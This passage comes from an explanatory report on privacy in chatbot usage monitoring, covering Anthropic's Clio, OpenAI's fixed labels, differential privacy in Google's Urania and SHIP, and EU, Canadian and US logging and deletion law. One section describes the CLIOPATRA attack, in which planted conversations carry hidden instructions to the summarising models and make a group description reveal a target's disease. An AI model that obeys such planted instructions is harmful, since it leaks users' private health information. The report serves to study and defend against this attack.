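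Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations but received only group descriptions and counts. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. The teams can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, so the pilot provides some of the outside scrutiny that critics of unchecked corporate power want. However, Anthropic chose the partners and reviewed every description before sharing it.

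Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even where there is none. The company withheld all answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected poor wording had made them misleading. It also points out that the 2024 accuracy tests covered only the topics of conversations, not judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

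Anthropic advises against using the sizes of Clio's open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so an apparent change from one month to the next may come from the method rather than the users. This makes the groups a poor tool for detecting drift.

### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) had a more restrictive design. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations but never saw any of the text. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details, and a model then sorted the messages into fixed categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The most detailed of the five sets of categories had 333 entries.

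They also compared about 130,000 users' jobs and education with their use of ChatGPT. They did this in a data clean room, which lets two organisations run approved calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 people.

A fixed label such as "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care" cannot reveal a name or an unusual phrase from a conversation, as a model-written description could. Fixed labels also keep the same meaning over time, which makes them useful for tracking long-term changes. Chatterji and colleagues found, for instance, that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

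Staff have to think of each category in advance, so with OpenAI's labels, the spam network that Clio found might have looked like an ordinary rise in writing tasks. OpenAI left out deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who had opted out of training and users who gave their age as under 18. This respects users' choices and protects children, but a company that monitored only the remaining users would miss some of the people most likely to suffer or cause harm.

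### Why layered filters can fail

Neither company can state a limit on how much its results reveal about one person. Clio's protection depends on models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will, especially after an update. Minimum group sizes can also fail to hide individual cases. In an example from Anthropic, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium, and omits the high category because it is too small. Readers can still work out that one conversation showed high frustration.

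An attacker can also fill a group with fake members. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried this in *CLIOPATRA* on their own copy of Clio, mixing invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 conversations that mention the known details and contain hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries. If the target's conversation joins them, the group reaches 50 and its description may name the disease. Otherwise Clio drops the group.

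When Claude models ran the copy, the attacker named the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from the known details. A more cautious attacker answered in only 17% of cases but was right every time. The attack worked best on Qwen models, succeeding in 81% of cases. The attack became much weaker as the dataset grew. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the cautious attacker still made no wrong guesses, but it succeeded against only 2% of targets even when it knew five symptoms.

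Across four families of models, the automated privacy check passed all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half the top privacy rating. Its stated reason was often that age, gender and illness are common details, although together they can identify one person.

Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but far too difficult for what the attacker would gain. It doesn't reveal which period a study covers until afterwards, analyses a random sample, and has staff review the results. It also gave a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the laboratory could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations. The objection is fair, although one of them, Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop its rival systems.

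Sampling makes the attack much harder. If Anthropic sampled 250,000 of 100 million conversations, the attacker would need to plant about 20,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Regular monitoring would improve the attacker's chances. If the company ran such a study every week and the target raised the subject every week, the target would have about a 12% chance of appearing in at least one sample within a year. To be ready every week, the attacker would have to plant about a million conversations over that year.

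### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. A method M meets the limit if the following holds for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set of possible results S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

- P(M(D) ∈ S) is the probability that the method gives a result in S when it runs on D.
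- ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. A smaller ε means more privacy.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, often one in 100,000 or less.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the man's question about depression is in the data. If δ is zero, one report can raise that suspicion only so far:

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can change (e^ε) | Highest level the 1% suspicion can reach |
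|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 17 | 24 million | Almost 100% |

These are worst cases, and a typical report reveals much less. Unlike Clio's filters, the limit holds no matter what the attacker already knows or how many conversations they plant.

Companies usually meet the limit by adding random noise. If each record can change a count by at most one, noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough. At an ε of 0.1, a count would typically be wrong by about 10. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of five meaningless.

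The guarantee covers only the published results. The software still reads the original conversations, and the company may still store them, so those conversations need separate protection, such as customer-held storage or confidential computing.

### How much detail Urania loses

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot conversations. Like Clio, the system groups similar conversations, but it adds noise when it chooses the groups and when it measures their size. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each group's description from the top keywords alone. That second model never receives the conversations, so it can't copy private details from them.

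Liu and colleagues measured how many topics from a simplified, unprotected version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each total in this table is the sum of the ε used at every stage, including creating the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups Urania produced fell from about 3,700 at the loosest finite privacy setting to 300 at the tightest. Even the tightest setting allows the odds to change by a factor of 148, so Urania lost most of the topics before its privacy guarantee became strong. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the unprotected system put the question under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

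When a model compared the summaries, it chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because the model gave both systems an average score below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the missing detail more than the model did.

Noise also made the *CLIOPATRA* attack less reliable. With Claude models, the cautious attacker was right 100% of the time against Clio but only 48% of the time against Urania with an ε of 25. This shows that noise helps in practice, but the result doesn't test the formal guarantee, because an ε that large gives almost no formal protection.

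Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports on what people ask the company's Nano Banana model to do when creating or editing images.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep more of the detail that analysts need. It turns the analysts' questions, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms, into the columns of a table. The system finds categories for each column, partly from noisy counts and partly by asking a model to suggest ones the counts missed. It then fills the table with artificial rows whose overall statistics resemble those of the real conversations. Analysts can query this table any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee, because they no longer use the original data.

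On a public set of chatbot conversations, SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest earlier method on questions with definite answers. It still answered some questions poorly, such as those about long sequences of changing topics. SHIP reduces privacy loss within one period, but the company still has to make a new table when new conversations arrive.

### A year of weekly reports

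Suppose a company publishes a weekly report with an ε of 0.1 and includes at most one conversation per person in each. Every conversation appears in only one report, so the limit on its privacy loss stays at 0.1 however long the monitoring lasts. But a person who uses the system every week may be in all 52 of a year's reports, and someone who wants to know about that person can combine them. Adding the weekly limits gives a yearly limit of 52 × 0.1 = 5.2 for that person.

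The advanced composition theorem, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010, gives a lower total in return for a small added probability of failure:

ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

Here k is the number of reports and δ′ is the added failure probability. With 52 reports and a δ′ of one in a million, the total is 3.79 + 0.55, or about 4.3. This is lower than 5.2 because the noise in each report is random, so it is very unlikely that every one of the 52 reports reveals as much as its limit allows.

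A 1% suspicion about the man could therefore rise to about 43% over the year using the theorem, or to 65% using simple addition. After three years, the theorem gives a total of 8.2, and the suspicion could reach 97%. With these numbers, simple addition gives the lower total until about week 35, so the theorem doesn't help over shorter periods.

Without the cap of one conversation per person, the guarantee would be much weaker. If the man had five conversations a week, his total for the year would be 26 by simple addition. Urania's guarantee covers only a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave open how to protect whole users and how to handle data that arrives continuously. A company also has to know which conversations belong to the same person to apply a cap, so it can't cut the link to the account before the analysis.

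A company could instead set a total ε for the year and divide it among its reports. To keep each person's total at 1 by simple addition, it would need to add noise of about 52 to every weekly count, 12 to every monthly count or 4 to every quarterly count. Quarterly reports would preserve the most detail but would be too slow to catch a fault like ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which lasted only days. More users help, because the counts grow while the noise stays the same size. Even so, an ε of 0.1 is one-fiftieth of the smallest total that Liu and colleagues tested.

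Anthropic's informal protections face a similar problem. The company argues that nobody could identify users by combining its studies, because each uses a different random sample and time period. It would revisit this argument if it began to support research that follows use over time.

### What group reports cannot show

The privacy measures that protect an ordinary user's conversations also hide an attacker's. If one person is planning to break into a network, their conversations will either fall into a large group about network security or form a group too small to report. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harm is absent.

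Some harms that affect thousands of people are too rare in a sample to reach the minimum group size for reporting. With a sample of 250,000 conversations and a minimum group size of 50, a harm has to occur in about one conversation in 5,000 before it is likely to appear. If a chatbot gave the same dangerous advice in 10,000 out of 100 million conversations, the sample would contain only about 25 cases. A larger sample would reveal rarer harms, but it would also contain more of each person's conversations. Harms to small communities are the most likely to go unnoticed, such as bad medical advice in a language that few users speak.

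Aggregate reports can't explain individual incidents. If a man is hurt after following a chatbot's advice about a medicine, investigators need to know what he asked and what it answered. A report that 2% of conversations concerned medicines would not help them.

When Anthropic runs Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. For studies of general use, Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that its employees get no access to raw conversations. When a safety run finds a suspicious group of conversations, designated staff may read them.

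## What the law requires to be recorded and deleted

For some AI systems, European law will soon require records that can explain what happened to one person, which group reports can't do. But European privacy law requires companies to limit the personal data they collect and delete it on time.

### Records the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logging only for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product covered by Annex I that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device.

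A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about their health. The Act therefore doesn't require OpenAI to log ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

The duties fall on providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use it in their work.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
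| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 12 requires logs of events rather than transcripts. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the logs are meant to identify situations in which the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people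 who checked the result. For every other high-risk system, the company has to work out which events to log.

The retention period must be at least six months and must suit the system's purpose. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the minimum does not apply where other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise.

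A serious incident under Article 73 can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, including discrimination. According to Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*.

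These deadlines are short for a company that has to reconstruct events from old logs, but the first report can be incomplete. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the European Commission's draft guidance says a provider may not alter the system during its investigation without telling the authorities if the change could affect later analysis. A developer that quickly retrains a faulty model could break this rule.

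### When the duties start

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, no company has to keep logs under Articles 12, 19 and 26 yet.

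Older systems may be exempt for longer. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the vendor significantly changes its design. This exemption matters less for tools built on language models, because vendors often replace the underlying model, which can be a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

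It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 apply yet. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and these two articles are in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats monitoring and incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, and the exemption for older systems applies to almost the whole Act, so it is hard to see which systems the two articles could bind today. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, which also fits a later start. A vendor that already sells a high-risk tool would still be wise to write its monitoring plan now.

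### What the GDPR limits

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 to personal data in every kind of AI system, including ordinary chatbots. Four of its rules affect monitoring most:

- **Purpose limitation:** a company must collect data for a specified purpose and may not reuse them in a way that is incompatible with it.
- **Data minimisation:** it may process only the data it needs for that purpose.
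- **Storage limitation:** it may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires.
- **Right to erasure:** people can demand deletion in certain cases, for instance when the company no longer needs the data. The company can refuse if a law requires it to keep them, or if it needs them for a legal claim.

The 2026 amendment states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from narrow provisions on testing for bias and on supervised trials. So a company generally can't use the AI Act to justify keeping more personal data.

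The GDPR probably limits what goes into the log and how long it can be kept after the six-month minimum, rather than cancelling the minimum. Although the minimum gives way to data protection law, the GDPR sets no number of months and accepts legal duties as a reason to keep data. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor AESIA (2025) likewise tells companies to keep records for an appropriate time and then delete them securely.

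### What happens to a job applicant's data

Suppose a pharmacy chain in Germany starts using a hiring tool that a vendor first sold in January 2028. A woman applies on 1 February. The tool gives her a low score that day, and a recruiter rejects her on 1 March.

The chain must keep the log entry until at least 1 August. German law gives a rejected applicant two months to complain of discrimination in writing and another three months to sue, so the last day she can sue is also 1 August. Deleting her records on 31 August would leave time for court papers to arrive.

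| Record | Reason to keep it | When it should go |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry with the time, tool version, applicant's code, score, any errors and the recruiter's decision | The AI Act requires logs of relevant events | 31 August |
| CV and cover letter | The chain may need them to answer a claim | 31 August |
| List matching codes to names | The chain needs it to find her entry | 31 August |
| Photograph that the tool doesn't use | None | The chain shouldn't ask for it |
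| Vendor's copy for training its next model | None under the AI Act | The vendor shouldn't make one without a separate legal basis |
| Monthly totals of men and women recommended and rejected | They help to reveal bias | They can stay for years if the groups are large enough |

If she asks the chain in April to delete everything, it can refuse to delete the log entry and probably the CV. It should tell her why it is keeping them and when it will delete them. If it had also put her on a list for future vacancies, it would normally have to take her off.

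Deleting her score on the day of the rejection would not have been better for her, because without the score and the CV she could hardly show that the tool had treated her unfairly. She also has a right to see her data, and the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in certain decisions about them.

Six months of data will often be too little to find bias. If the tool recommends 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, the chain needs about 290 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 men and 100 women applying a year, that takes almost three years. But the comparison requires only four totals (men recommended, men rejected, women recommended and women rejected), so the chain can delete the individual records on time and keep the totals.

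Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability is harder because the GDPR gives such data special protection. A new Article 4a in the AI Act allows their use for this testing as an exception, if anonymised or artificial data would not be enough. Nobody outside the company may have access to the data, so the chain could not pass them to the vendor. The chain must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

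The vendor doesn't need its own copy of the log either. The retention duty covers only logs under a company's control, so the two companies can agree that the chain alone will keep the log. The vendor still has to monitor the tool after sale, but the chain can send it totals and fault reports.

The schedule has to allow for emergencies. If the chain discovers in May that the tool marks women down for maternity leave, it must tell the vendor and the authorities immediately. It should then stop deleting the affected records, including hers, until the investigation ends.

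### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated how OpenAI handled its training data and its users' conversations. They interviewed OpenAI's employees, studied its written answers and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory. The federal office's report, *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), appeared on 6 May, three years after the investigation began.

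They asked whether OpenAI:

1. had an appropriate purpose and collected only what it needed
2. obtained valid consent
3. was open about its practices
4. took reasonable steps to make what ChatGPT says about people accurate
5. let people see, correct and delete their data
6. had proper rules for keeping and destroying data
7. took responsibility for the data it held

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that the investigation covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI retired in July 2024 and April 2025. The findings therefore describe OpenAI's early practices better than its current ones, although the regulators also considered changes it made later.

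All four regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate aim but found that OpenAI had gathered far too much from public websites, including social media and discussion forums. They judged its use of people's conversations with ChatGPT more leniently, because training on these helped improve the answers and OpenAI had unlinked the conversations from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying details.

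The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training on conversations, even though its purpose was legitimate. The company's filter could not keep out all sensitive information, and many users did not know that human trainers might read what they wrote. Quebec's regulator considered the notice adequate for people with an account or the mobile app, but not for users of the free web version. It also found that training on chats should have been off by default.

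OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a finished policy for keeping and deleting personal data. It told the investigators that it stored conversations used for training for up to three years, but its help article on retention did not mention this limit. It had no retention schedule for data copied from websites, which it kept "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models". OpenAI argued that it needs old datasets to repeat experiments, audit its models and improve its filters. These needs are real but have no natural end, so without a review date they could justify keeping everything.

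OpenAI also explained why it can't remove one person's data from a trained model. Each training step builds on all the earlier ones, and no index shows which data changed which of the model's weights. Instead, it blocks the person's details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training, but only if it can confirm that the details belong to the person asking. This is often impossible for someone with a common name. To block a name, OpenAI also has to keep that name on a list.

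OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made several changes. It adopted a formal retention policy, built a better filter for personal details and moved old datasets to a locked archive. It also promised to:

- warn people who use ChatGPT without logging in, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and train on them (by 6 August 2026)
- provide exports of personal data that are easier to read (by 6 November 2026)
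- show the regulators that it doesn't use archived datasets to develop models (by 6 November 2026)
- send the regulators evidence of its progress every quarter until it has met all its commitments

The regulators had recommended a stronger warning, a permanent and conspicuous notice in ChatGPT about the consequences of sharing sensitive information.

The regulators disagreed about whether this was enough. The federal office found the complaint justified but "conditionally resolved". British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI has not obtained, and cannot obtain, the consent their laws require for data copied from the web. Quebec considered consent and retention unresolved. It objected that OpenAI had not specifically told users it might keep their data as a historical record for research, and recommended that OpenAI either tell them so or, once it no longer needs the data, destroy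 or anonymise it.

They mostly agreed on the facts but split because their laws differ. The federal law leaves more room to balance privacy against business needs. But the federal office also argued that people now understand better how companies use their data for training, which is doubtful. DuckDuckGo's survey of US adults a month later suggests that many still don't understand this. Canadians may be better informed, but the office would need evidence of that.

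The investigation ended in recommendations, not fines or orders. The federal office cannot issue orders, but its provincial counterparts can, and Quebec's has left open the possibility of further action.

### What US law adds

The United States has no general federal rule on how long a company must or may keep chatbot conversations. Various narrower laws apply instead.

State laws on the most advanced models deal mainly with incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. Developers need good records to meet these deadlines, but neither law sets a retention period for users' conversations.

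Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, require closer monitoring of users' messages. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and directing users to help. California's SB 243 has required a similar procedure since January 2026. From July 2027, operators must also tell California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including any personal information. They can do this by keeping a count of referrals, without storing the conversations.

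Since May 2025, Utah has barred suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' messages, with some exceptions.

A 2024 federal law requires companies that report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC to preserve what they reported for a year. This requirement applies only to the reported material.

Wiretap law can also make a record illegal, depending on who receives it. Federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, while California requires everyone's consent. A company that logs its own chatbot's conversations is usually a participant, so the risk arises mainly when an outside company also receives them. California's law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, the amount Saje Lim is demanding from OpenAI over the trackers on its website.

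In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon complained that Google's AI software listened to their calls. Google argued that it was only the companies' tool. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let the case proceed because Google could allegedly use the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it did. Other judges have asked for evidence of actual use. Under the *Ambriz* approach, a business that wants an outside company to monitor its chatbot should choose one that has no right or technical means to reuse the conversations. This restriction resembles the GDPR's purpose limitation, although it comes from a law written for telephone taps.

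### Whether the duties conflict

For most monitoring, a company can obey both record-keeping and privacy laws. Record-keeping laws mostly require records of events, incidents and totals, while privacy laws mainly restrict keeping identifiable content that the company no longer needs. One Canadian privacy law, British Columbia's, imposes both duties. An organisation that uses personal information to make a decision about someone must keep it for at least a year so that the person can see it, and must destroy it once it serves no legal or business purpose.

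Narrow logs help most, because a company can't leak or misuse text it never stored. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, recommends logging only what Article 12's three purposes require and replacing names with codes where possible. But a log can be too narrow. If the hiring tool records only scores, an investigator can't find out why it marked one applicant down. The chain therefore needs to keep the CV too, but it can store it separately and let fewer people open it.

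Separate storage also makes deletion easier. The Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years, for example, which is harmless if the documents describe the system and contain no applicants' data. But if an engineer pastes real CVs into them as examples, the chain must either edit the documents or keep those CVs for far too long.

An authority or court can stop a company from deleting records on the dates it has fixed. The EU's AI Office, which supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, can order a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Like the order to preserve ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case, a broad demand could override a company's promises to its users. Suppose the pharmacy chain receives 5,000 applications a year, of which 200 are for the type of job under investigation. Stopping all deletion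 for two years would leave it with 10,000 records it would otherwise have deleted, compared with 400 if it preserved only the relevant applications. Authorities should therefore name the records they need and set a date for reviewing the order.

Two conflicts remain even with careful design. A company can't fully honour a person's erasure request once it has trained a model on their data, so it has to decide what to leave out before training. A US court may also order a company to keep conversations that European law requires it to delete, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

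Companies also keep much more than the law requires. None of these laws requires OpenAI to store a consumer's chats until the user deletes them, or Anthropic to keep classifier scores for up to seven years. The companies chose those periods and could shorten them.
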